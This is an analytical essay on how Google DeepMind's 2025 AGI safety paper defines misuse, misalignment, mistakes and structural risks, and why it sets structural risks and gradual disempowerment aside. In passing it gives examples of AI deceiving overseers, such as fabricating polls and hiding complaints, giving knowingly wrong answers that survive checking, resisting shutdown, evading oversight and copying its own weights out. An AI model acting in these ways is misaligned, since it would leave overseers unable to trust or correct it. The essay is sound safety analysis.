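# Structural risks and the scope of Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety

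## The April 2025 paper and its four areas of risk

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single one of them could have prevented the harm just by behaving differently. For instance, if several companies each shorten their safety testing because their competitors do, restraint by one company would not prevent the resulting harm. An April 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, lists structural risks among four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The paper sets aside both structural risks and the mistakes that AI systems make unknowingly. It concentrates on misuse, where a person uses an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment, where the system itself knowingly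 acts against its developer's intent.

Where a laboratory draws such a line matters more when its parent company also sells the technology. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models, which Google builds into its products and rents to other firms. Its researchers have obvious reasons to focus on problems that engineers can solve, but the company also has a commercial interest in how many of the remaining problems count as its responsibility. That interest alone doesn't show whether the line is in the right place.

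### Authors, readers and status

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups, Google Brain, in 2023. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out in 145 pages how the laboratory means to avoid severe harm from AGI. Its 30 authors all did the work at Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah is listed first, followed by 23 "core contributors" in alphabetical order and then six others, including Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Allan Dafoe, who helped bring the term "structural risk" into the AI debate in 2019.

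Google DeepMind released the paper on 2 April 2025 with a blog post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which presented it as a starting point for conversations with the rest of the industry. The researchers chose the areas they judged most important for a frontier AI company (one that works on the most capable models) to invest in. They also hoped to bring such companies closer to common standards, since competition could otherwise weaken safety. In Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), Legg denied that the paper is a recipe developers can follow to make everything fine.

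Shah and colleagues call their work a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution", and they expect to revise it. The closest thing to a commitment is the separate Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's published policy tying dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Shah and colleagues say this framework puts their approach to misuse into practice.

In 2026 people were still discussing whether to call the paper a plan. In the comments under *AI 157: Burn the Boats* (2026), a newsletter post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, one reader argued that a safety plan would have to list the main ways things could go wrong and give a response to each. The paper has a section on amplified oversight, the use of AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, but it does not estimate how likely that research is to fail or provide a fallback if it does. Shah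 accepted this reading and replied that he almost never calls the paper a plan, mostly because people in AI safety have given the word a special meaning. He would still find it misleading to say that Google DeepMind has no plan. He argued that the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, probably had no long section on what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked either. His critic answered that everyone could see that deadlock would mean a return to the arms race, whereas outsiders have little idea what Google DeepMind would do if amplified oversight fell short, and so cannot judge whether to let it go ahead.

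The label affects what the paper should cover. A laboratory can publish a research agenda on two risks out of four without implying anything about the other two, but a plan for keeping AGI safe should address all four, if only by noting who else is dealing with the rest. The paper's modest label counts in its favour, though the publicity was less modest. Dragan and colleagues described a "systematic and comprehensive approach" that explores all four areas "with a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment", and Axios reported that Google offers ways to reduce the risks in each category. In the paper itself, safeguards against misuse fill about fourteen pages and those against misalignment about thirty-eight. Structural risks get roughly one page, which consists mostly of examples.

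### AGI and severe harm

Google DeepMind's blog post and paper, released on the same day, define AGI differently. The blog post defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The paper uses a stricter definition, taken from a scale of AGI levels that Google DeepMind researchers had proposed in 2023. It focuses on the fourth level, "Exceptional AGI", which matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues explain that this level is only an illustration, because different harms depend on different capabilities and do not all arise at a single threshold. They thought it plausible that someone would develop AI this powerful by 2030.

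The paper covers only severe harm, which it defines as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It sets no exact threshold. Harms that happen regularly fall below it, so a self-driving car crash does not count, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly counts. The paper leaves the cases in between to be decided by society, according to its tolerance for risk, rather than by Google DeepMind.

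"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" favours a strategy of "observe and mitigate" for most risks of a new technology. A company releases the technology in stages, to more people each time, and watches for harm through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws. It then adds stricter safeguards against the harms that have occurred. Premature rules can reduce the benefits of a technology more than they reduce the harm. The paper's example is airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains and did not make flying less safe.

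The strategy fails when the first incident could be a catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation, because there would have been no second attempt. Shah and colleagues want the same kind of precaution against severe harm from AGI, with work starting before anyone has seen the dangerous capability. They acknowledge that this creates an "evidence dilemma", because early safeguards rest on thin evidence and some will prove unnecessary or do damage.

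The paper sorts risks by how foreseeable the underlying capabilities are. It calls for research now on risks from capabilities that current methods could plausibly produce, and defers the rest. The deferred risks include novel risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it learns and reasons in use. The paper argues that waiting is safe because AI capabilities do not usually jump unless inputs such as computing power jump too, so researchers should see a deferred risk coming. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025), was not willing to rely on that. He argued that capability can rise smoothly while the risk that goes with it appears all at once, and that an expected development can still happen very fast.

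Structural risks fall outside this sorting. Shah and colleagues exclude them because of the kind of remedy they need and who could supply it, and do not claim that the capabilities behind them are too remote to study. The definition of severe harm may also narrow the scope, because it refers to incidents, which happen at a particular time. A slow loss of human influence could damage humanity as much as any attack without ever producing an incident, and Shah and colleagues note that their own examples of structural risk "may or may not count as severe harm". Slow harms could be observed first and mitigated later as long as people can still reverse them after noticing them, but this does not work for lock-in, where a state of affairs such as a dictatorship becomes very hard to undo.

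### The four areas and their safeguards

The table gives the four definitions with the paper's examples. The last column lists what the authors regard as the key driver of each risk.

| Area | Definition | Example | Key driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally has an AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | An AI system helps a hacker to attack critical infrastructure | The user is an adversary |
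| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | An AI system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it knows them to be wrong | The AI system is an adversary |
| Mistakes | An AI system directly causes harm through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that they will have harmful consequences the developer did not intend | An AI agent running a power grid does not know that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut | The real world is complex |
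| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems together produce a harm that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented | None beside the definition; a longer list includes AI systems gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities | Incentives, culture and similar forces |

Whether a harmful output counts as misalignment depends partly on whether the AI system "knows" the reason for it, and Shah and colleagues define knowing broadly. A system knows the reason if that reason lies inside the system or its training, even if the system can't put it into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the reason. A model that rejects loan applications more often when they come from a minority group therefore counts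 as misaligned, even if nothing in it resembles a plan or a wish. If the reason lies outside the system, the case falls under another area of risk. For example, an AI system that jokes about death when nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake.

The word "short" in the definition of mistakes distinguishes them from structural risks. Society stays roughly the same during a short run of outputs, whereas structural harm builds up as society changes. In their fuller discussion, the authors describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI system intends and that develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The definition in the table instead depends on whether changing one person or one system would have prevented the harm, regardless of how fast it developed or whether anyone intended it.

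The definitions of misuse and misalignment both require harm to go against the developer's intent, so neither covers harm that a developer intends.

The paper groups harms that call for similar safeguards, rather than sorting them by subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. To counter misuse, a developer tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, if it does, keeps them from the wrong people. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors use, restricts access to vetted customers and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. To counter misalignment, the developer tries to train a model that pursues the intended goals and, in case that fails, treats the model like an employee who may be disloyal, with narrow permissions and close monitoring. The grouping is useful to an engineer because the broad method stays the same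 whether the feared result is a cyberattack or an epidemic.

Structural risks fit the scheme badly. The authors say that these risks often each need a bespoke approach, and that a single technical solution is unlikely to address all or most of them. If the areas are meant to group harms that share a safeguard, then structural risks, the fourth area, are closer to what is left over than to a group. The label may still be helpful, but setting the area aside excludes many unrelated problems at once, possibly including some where a developer has something specific to offer.

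Shah and colleagues write that the four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and that many real cases will be mixtures. A misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the laboratory, which would combine misalignment and misuse. For such cases, Shah and colleagues advise drawing on the safeguards for each area involved. When a harm is partly structural, the paper therefore still covers any part of it that comes through a bad actor or a misaligned system.

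### Loss of control in three pieces

Loss of control illustrates how the grouping works. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats it as one subject with several forms. In active loss of control, an AI system works to evade or undermine human oversight. This may be intentional, meaning that somebody directed the system to do so, or unintentional. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising oversight, perhaps because they have come to rely on decisions they no longer understand.

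Shah and colleagues divide loss of control among three of their four areas of risk. They class active loss of control as misuse if it is intentional and as misalignment if it is unintentional, and they class passive loss of control as a structural risk. Someone trying to release an uncontrollable AI system resembles a terrorist seeking help with a weapon, and Shah and colleagues expect the safeguards for the two cases to be similar. Preventing a system from escaping without being told to requires better training and closer supervision of the system itself.

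A country could lose control of its electricity grid to AI in several ways. A saboteur might instruct an AI system to seize it. The grid's own AI system might learn to resist shutdown. Or the operators might hand over one decision after another for twenty years, each time for good reasons, until nobody is left who could run the grid without AI. The result is much the same in each case, but of these three routes, only the last is outside the paper's scope. Gradual disempowerment, a closely related risk, is also outside its scope. In that scenario, humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, with no single takeover.

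The split makes good sense for organising research but works less well as a guide to which risks are covered. Google DeepMind has an approach to the active forms of loss of control but not to the passive one, and the paper gives no argument that the passive form is less likely or less grave.

Shah and colleagues similarly divide power concentration between two of the four areas. The term means that a few people or organisations gain lasting control over others, by force, by law or through markets. Under misuse, they warn that AI may concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it, because a bad actor with automated helpers depends less on other people's cooperation. Under structural risks, they list surveillance and the lock-in of dictatorships. Whether their safeguards are meant to apply therefore depends on how the power is gained.

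### Fault and remedy

Mowshowitz read the four areas as "kind of a taxonomy of fault". The fault is the user's in misuse and the AI system's in both misalignment and mistakes, deliberate in the first and accidental in the second. With structural risks, as he put it, "Nothing is ever anyone's fault per se". The paper partly supports this reading. Its overview describes structural risks as cases where "no single agent is at fault", and the authors give bad intent, and which actor has it, as an example of what distinguishes the areas.

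Mowshowitz objects that fault is a poor guide to causes, and he found two cases that the four areas miss. In one, a person defers to an AI system's advice for so long that he loses the ability to run his own life. Mowshowitz calls this the Whispering Earring problem, after a short story about an earring whose advice is always good for the wearer, and considers it a one-person version of gradual disempowerment. Nobody has misused the AI system, and it has made no error. The case also fits poorly under structural risks, which the authors define by interactions among many people or systems, because it involves only one user and one system. The other case is human error, where the AI system does what the user wanted but the user was wrong.

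One of his readers did not see the earring as a harm, replying that most people run their lives badly and would gain from an assistant that argued them into better habits. The disagreement illustrates a difficulty that Shah and colleagues raise about structural risks in general, that deciding what should count as a solution may itself need political discussion. Mowshowitz still thought the list was close to complete if each area is read broadly. He was more worried that people would define the areas too narrowly.

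If the four areas of risk were grouped by fault, nobody would be obliged to do anything about structural risks. But Shah and colleagues say they grouped risks by safeguard, so a developer's responsibility depends on what it can do, and it may well be able to reduce a harm for which it is not to blame. It therefore seems fair to judge their boundary by that standard and not by the more lenient standard of fault.

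### What the authors address and what they set aside

The authors discuss only technical measures against misuse and misalignment, leaving out governance, meaning laws, standards and agreements among developers. They exclude mistakes and structural risks entirely, for largely different reasons in each case.

Shah and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering should be enough to handle mistakes. Testing and similar precautions are largely effective when no adversary is looking for weak points, and the authors expect them to work on AI systems' errors much as they have on human ones. Where there are adversaries, defences strong enough to stop them should also catch innocent errors. Severe harm from human mistakes is already extremely unlikely, though the authors concede that this is partly because the threshold for severe harm is so high.

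The authors see two settings in which a mistake might still be catastrophic. In scientific research, an AI system could develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which scientists have already warned about. In the military, competition could push AI into service despite the risks. Although mistakes are out of scope, the authors suggest four remedies: making AI systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking each action automatically before it takes effect, and releasing systems in stages.

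The paper's argument for leaving out mistakes is persuasive as engineering. It assumes that people will apply ordinary precautions to AI, which Mowshowitz observed would be a considerable improvement on practice at the time. He also expected AI systems to keep making increasingly important mistakes for a long time, though he did not object to the paper leaving them out. The military exception is harder to address through engineering, because rivalry between states would lead them to field a system before it was ready. The resulting mistake would have a structural cause that better testing does not remove.

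The authors make no comparable argument about structural risks. They call these risks serious, don't call them unlikely, and point to no established practice that already controls them. They exclude structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to create.

### Principled and convenient boundaries

A boundary is principled if its stated reasons are applied consistently and would bind any developer, whatever its interests. It is convenient if it follows the developer's interests where its stated reasons would put it elsewhere. Neither term is a judgement about motive, since the paper's thirty authors may have had different motives and nobody outside the laboratory can inspect them. Outsiders can check whether the boundary falls where the stated reasons put it, and three questions help with that.

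*Do the authors apply their stated reasons consistently?* If a reason for excluding one risk applies equally to a risk they include, something other than that reason must explain where they drew the line. A single case would prove little, because the authors expect the areas to overlap, but a pattern of such cases would be stronger evidence.

A research team can properly leave work to legislators or to colleagues in another department, but whoever takes it on needs the authority, information and time to do it. Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical side, and Legg told Axios that AGI "can and should be regulated", so the company's researchers do at least name a recipient for the work. Mowshowitz was content with this because he thinks Google is in no position to govern and that it is right to identify a problem one cannot solve. His argument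 is strongest for problems that only a state can handle. It is weaker where the work needs data or access that only the developer has, because the recipient then cannot start without the developer's help.

*Does the limit on scope spare the company expenses that its own reasons would require?* Nearly every limit on scope saves someone effort, so a saving alone means little. But if a problem is left out because a developer cannot solve it alone, that reason does not justify leaving out partial measures that a developer can take alone. If those measures turn out to be expensive and the limit excludes them anyway, the company saves money that it should spend by its own argument.

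The exclusion of mistakes meets all three criteria fairly well. Any developer could give the same reason for it, and would have to accept the same exceptions. Safety engineers are left to do the work, and they already have methods for it. Although mistakes are out of scope, the authors still recommend keeping AI systems out of extreme-stakes situations, and following that advice could lose an AI company business.

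## The meaning of "structural risk" from 2019 to 2025

The exclusion of structural risks is harder to judge than the exclusion of mistakes, partly because the term "structural risk" has changed meaning. The term goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an article on the national security website Lawfare. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Dafoe later joined DeepMind and co-wrote the 2025 paper, which cites the article. *Thinking About Risks From AI* proposed a "structural perspective" on AI risks of every kind, whereas the 2025 paper treats structural risks as a separate area of risk.

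### The 2019 article

People who wrote about the dangers of AI at the time usually sorted them into misuse, such as faking a video of a politician, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before a harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. This focus leads to narrow remedies, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for offenders. The chain of causes is often much longer, and policymakers could intervene earlier in it.

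Their first illustration is the prominent view that Europe's railways helped to cause the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which left little room for waiting even if it only wanted to defend itself. Historians still dispute how much this mattered. If it did matter, the railways contributed to the war while working as intended and without anyone misusing them.

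Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI can change people's incentives and that incentives can change how people build AI. Nuclear deterrence was their main example of AI changing incentives. Deterrence works as long as a country that suffers a nuclear attack could still strike back. AI might help a state track an enemy's missiles and submarines by processing more data, and a government that feared losing its weapons would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI systems, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

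The two authors used a real accident to show how incentives affect AI, and it is the best documented of the three examples. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The crash at first looked like a purely technical failure, and commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

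Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that without a structural perspective, AI policy would focus on "too narrow a range of problems and too limited a set of solutions". Someone who sees the Uber crash only as an accident will ask for better sensors and more capable engineers, but is less likely to consider regulation and legal liability, which could stop firms from competing at the expense of safety.

They explained the difference in terms of what would have to change to reduce the risk. People who think about misuse or accidents look for one agent, a malicious user or a careless engineer, who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if that agent had acted differently. Similarly, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what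 set the snow moving.

Many remedies therefore require collective action. According to the article, new norms and institutions need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor them and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. The article, which Dafoe co-wrote before he joined Google DeepMind, supports the company's argument that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat the difficulty of creating these as a reason to start early, whereas the 2025 paper gives it as a reason to leave structural risks out. The two positions are compatible if somebody else addresses those risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing about public policy and did not say how much of this work should fall to a developer.

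### From a perspective to an area

Dafoe's wording soon began to shift. One of his slides from June 2019, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), is titled "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence" and lists eight "structural sources of risk", including unclear responsibility, competitive incentives and the speed at which the problem changes. Much the same list appears earlier in the slides as a set of properties that make AI hard to govern. The listed items are conditions that can make many different harms more likely.

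In *AI Governance* (2020), Dafoe wrote that people need "the lens of structural risks" as well as the lenses of misuse and accident. His example was the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. He argued that it is hard to blame any one person or group for these, or to find a single agent whose behaviour one could change to avert them. This is close to the 2025 definition, although Dafoe was still describing a way of looking at risks rather than a class of harms.

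By 2022 people were using the term for several different ideas. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post that Sam Clarke wrote with Jess Whittlestone, tried to restore the original sense. Clarke and Whittlestone pointed out that anyone can take a structural perspective on any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They thought it better to ask how large a part incentives play in a given risk, or how much changing them would reduce it. They accepted that some risks arise mostly from structural causes. For example, competent and well-meaning people might gradually hand control to AI systems because they could not otherwise stay competitive. They wrote that one could define a category around such cases, but that its boundaries would be vague.

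Shah and colleagues defined structural risk as a category and put it out of scope. Setting aside a structural perspective would have been harder, because it would have meant ignoring incentives in the study of misuse and misalignment as well. The paper does consider incentives when it warns of "a potential race to the bottom on safety" under competitive pressure, but it leaves to governance the question of why a developer might neglect its safeguards.

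Readers have understood the new area in different ways. Axios described it as harm from interacting AI agents, while Fortune (2025) wrote of conflicting incentives between groups such as countries. *How are AI agents used* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call, adopts all four areas and says that the structural risks of AI agents are "mostly theoretical". This is reasonable if the term means harm from agents replacing human operators in large numbers, which is the study's concern. The description would not fit the 2019 perspective, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe could cite an actual death.

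The older view has not disappeared. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, one participant called interactions among AI systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk.

### Two definitions in one paper

The 2025 paper defines structural risks in two ways, and some cases meet only one of the definitions. In its summary, structural risks are harms that several parties produce together and that changing just one of them would not have prevented. The fuller discussion in Section 4.4 instead requires that the harm be unintended and have a slow cause. Shah and colleagues do not explain how the two definitions fit together.

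| Invented case | Counterfactual test in the summary | No intent and a slow cause, in Section 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of groups deliberately flood an election with AI-made falsehoods | Structural, because stopping one group would change little | Not structural, because the groups intend the harm |
| Trading systems set off one another's selling and ruin a market within minutes | Structural, if no change to one system would have stopped it | Probably not structural, because it happens too fast |
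| One person slowly leaves every decision to an AI assistant | Not structural, because there is only one person and one system | Structural |

Mowshowitz thought the four areas had missed the Whispering Earring problem, though he noted that Google DeepMind's paper classes it as a structural risk. Section 4.4 allows for this by naming "individual human proclivities" as one possible source. The paper cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article there, although that article contrasted structure with the behaviour of individuals. Mowshowitz also counted one AI system causing another to make an error as a structural risk. This fits the summary better than Section 4.4, because such an error could happen in seconds.

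The requirement that the cause be slow also fits poorly with the earlier examples. Dafoe's slides counted the speed of AI's development among the structural sources of risk. In the nuclear example, AI might weaken deterrence over many years, but leaders in a crisis might then have only minutes to decide. People would have plenty of time to act on the slow cause if they recognised it before the crisis.

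The two definitions seem to have different purposes. Section 4.4 uses intent and time to distinguish structural risks from the other three areas. The counterfactual test concerns what a change in one person or one system could achieve. It is more relevant to the paper's scope, since the paper excludes structural risks partly because a developer would find them much harder to address.

The definition of misalignment also affects which risks count as structural. Some researchers, including Andrew Critch and David Krueger, had included the problem of making many AI systems serve many people in their work on alignment. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of misalignment covers only a subset of the usual concerns, and that most harms from the many-system problem would be primarily structural in their terminology. Their narrower definition therefore places work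 that others call alignment under structural risks, which the paper leaves out.

### The counterfactual test as a matter of degree

Suppose five companies are developing powerful AI. Each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it hurries and a 1% chance if it is careful, and these chances are independent. If all five hurry, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 41%. If only one company is careful, the risk is still about 35%. If all five are careful, it falls to about 5%.

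One company's caution removes only about 6 of the 36 percentage points the five could remove together, which is the kind of situation Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. With only two companies, however, the total risk is 19% if both hurry, 11% if one is careful and 2% if both are. One company's caution therefore removes about 8 of the 17 avoidable points, nearly half.

Under the paper's definition, a risk is either structural or not, but cases like these are a matter of degree. The larger one developer's share of a risk, the less structural the risk is, and the weaker that developer's case for leaving it to others. Even among five companies, cutting the risk of a disaster by 6 percentage points would be well worthwhile.

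These figures assume that a company's caution does not affect its rivals. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that when people push history in one direction, the system sometimes pushes back with equal force. He attributed much of this to military and economic competition, because a group that adopts a useful technology puts pressure on the rest. If the careful company lost customers to its four rivals, and this raised each rival's risk from 10% to 12%, the total would return to about 41%. If its example instead persuaded one rival to be careful too, the total would fall to about 29%. A developer therefore cannot work out its share from its own conduct alone.

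Dafoe thinks individuals matter as well as structure. He told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments in history a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few key people, and he gave this as a reason for advising DeepMind's leaders from inside the company.

The result of the test also depends on whether one applies it before or after the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked whether a change in one agent would alter the level of risk, whereas the test in the 2025 paper is whether such a change would have prevented the harm. If one of the five companies causes a disaster, its own caution would probably have prevented it, since caution removes nine tenths of its risk. The disaster then seems to result from one company's carelessness, even though the risk looked largely structural beforehand.

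Uber's crash is a real example of this. Leaving on the car's emergency brake, which is one of the system's safety controls, would have prevented the death. By the paper's wording, the crash was therefore not a structural harm, even though it was the 2019 article's main example of how incentives shape AI. A single road death is far below the paper's threshold for severe harm, but a laboratory might switch off a safeguard on a much more dangerous system for similar reasons. The paper would then cover the safeguard but not the pressure to switch it off.

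### Disputes over blame and breadth

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (January 2023) criticized the older division of risks into accidents and misuse. He was writing about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He thought "accident" makes such a catastrophe sound unpredictable and "misuse" makes it sound like the work of a villain. He expected something in between, in which reckless or negligent developers accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

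A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the grades the law recognises between intent and accident: harm as a known side effect, recklessness and negligence. The 2025 definitions do not include these grades. They refer to what the developer intended but not to what it should have foreseen.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the 2025 paper, disagreed with Krueger about what the words imply. He wrote that when a company's product fails, calling it an accident sounds more like blame, because people ask why the company didn't deal with the problem. For instance, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounded more as if "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Krueger acknowledged the point, but feared that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers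 only had to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives for developers to be less careful.

Two years later, the overview in Shah's own paper likewise described structural risks as no single agent's fault. His forum comment shows that he had noticed how the word can shift blame away from developers. The comment is weak evidence of his settled view, however, and nothing in it suggests that he wanted to protect them from blame.

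Scott Emmons, another of the paper's later authors, asked under the same post where the word "structural" came from, since the related work he had seen used "systemic". Krueger held that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. He recommended the post by Clarke and Whittlestone as a primer, although they had argued that such proportions make no sense. A later commenter on their post doubted that the term was worth having. The commenter argued that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and usually through a mixture, so sorting risks by their main cause adds little.

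Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, kept the term and broadened it, arguing that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He divided structural risks into three classes according to where the trouble starts:

- *Antecedent structural causes* are existing pressures or norms that lead to a harm, as when competition drives a company to release a model before it has tested it thoroughly.
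- *Antecedent AI system causes* start with the technology. Kilian's main example is the effect of social media algorithms on people's preferences and politics.
- *Deleterious feedback loops* arise when technology and social pressures keep reinforcing each other, as in an arms race.

Kilian conceded that this is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, because each interaction leads to others. The classes help trace how a harm came about, but they exclude very little. They even include using AI to design a biological weapon, which Shah and colleagues treat as misuse. A laboratory that excluded structural risks in Kilian's sense would have almost nothing left to work on, so a research agenda that leaves out structural risks needs a narrower definition. The counterfactual test is narrow enough, but anyone who relies on it has to consider how much of each risk one developer could remove. Shah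 and colleagues do not consider this for any of the structural risks they list.

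## The harms the paper lists and sets aside

Section 4.4 of the 2025 paper ends with eight bullet points giving examples of structural risks to individuals, societies and the world. Shah and colleagues leave these problems, and all their possible combinations, to future work. The risks vary widely in severity, and include both people getting less satisfaction from their work and humanity losing control of its future.

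The table sets each example beside the nearest problem that the authors do address under misuse or misalignment.

| Level | Example in Section 4.4 | Nearest problem within the paper's scope |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | AI companions and entertainment draw people away from real relationships and pursuits | Models that tell users what they want to hear (misalignment) |
| Individual | People feel less sense of achievement as AI does more of their work | None |
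| Individual | Most information comes from AI, so people no longer know what to trust | Deepfakes and mass persuasion (misuse) |
| Society | AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities, and humanity gradually loses control | AI systems that actively evade control (misalignment) |
| Society | Misinformation and inequality strain democracy, while surveillance helps dictatorships to last | Persuasion, and bad actors who need fewer human helpers (misuse) |
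| Society | Everyone relies on the same assistant for moral decisions, which locks in values | AI systems that manipulate people for their supposed good (misalignment) |
| Society | AI systems may be conscious, which raises the question of how to treat them | None |
| World | AI upsets the balance between attack and defence, for instance by making attacks easier to deny | AI tools for attackers and for defenders (misuse) |

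Six of the eight excluded examples closely resemble harms within the paper's scope, so the exclusion is narrower than it looks. The difference is often whether anyone deceives or attacks. One of Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment is an AI system that helps plan a city. It favours one layout for every neighbourhood, so it fabricates polls that support its plan and hides the complaints. An honest system could produce the same city if the planners got used to accepting its advice, and the paper would then treat the result as structural.

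Whether harm from an AI companion counts as misalignment or as structural depends on what the developer intended. A model that flatters its users against the developer's wishes is misaligned. But if a company designs a companion to keep lonely people talking and it does so, the model is working as intended, and any harm to the users' friendships is structural.

At the global level, Shah and colleagues mention only the balance between attack and defence. A country that can't tell who attacked it doesn't know whom to punish, so its threats of retaliation deter fewer attackers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described a similar danger in computer networks, where governments that expect attack to outpace defence may break into one another's systems first. In their discussion of misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping dangerous capabilities from bad actors and using AI to repair weak points in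 critical infrastructure. Those measures would do less about governments that lawfully acquire the same capabilities and alarm one another.

### Gradual disempowerment

The gravest example on the list is the gradual loss of control, for which Shah and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025).

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people to do the work, and they suggest that this may matter even more. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

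In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee mainly because someone pays them to work. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the money, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. This could happen without any company wanting it, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to faster rivals. Hiring a person also involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while running an AI system brings few comparable costs. The change can speed up when people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear.

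Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with today's "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup, but AI systems under the government's control would not do either.

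The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out with their communities. Once AI systems also create and pass on ideas, the survival of a harmful idea depends less on the wellbeing of the people who hold it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and these entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but the character persisted partly because machines reproduce it easily.

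Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture may not correct one another, because a correction in one can shift the burden to another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would replace the lost wages, but it would also make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, which could plausibly lead to human extinction.

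This could happen even if every AI system did what its operators wanted. Suppose a company's system cuts costs as its managers ask, a tax office's system collects the money due, and a ministry's system drafts the laws its ministers want. A safety test of any one system would find nothing wrong, but together they could produce a country with little need for most of its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and they say nobody has a plausible plan for preventing this outcome. This example meets both of the 2025 paper's definitions of structural risk.

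### Ownership, warnings and resistance

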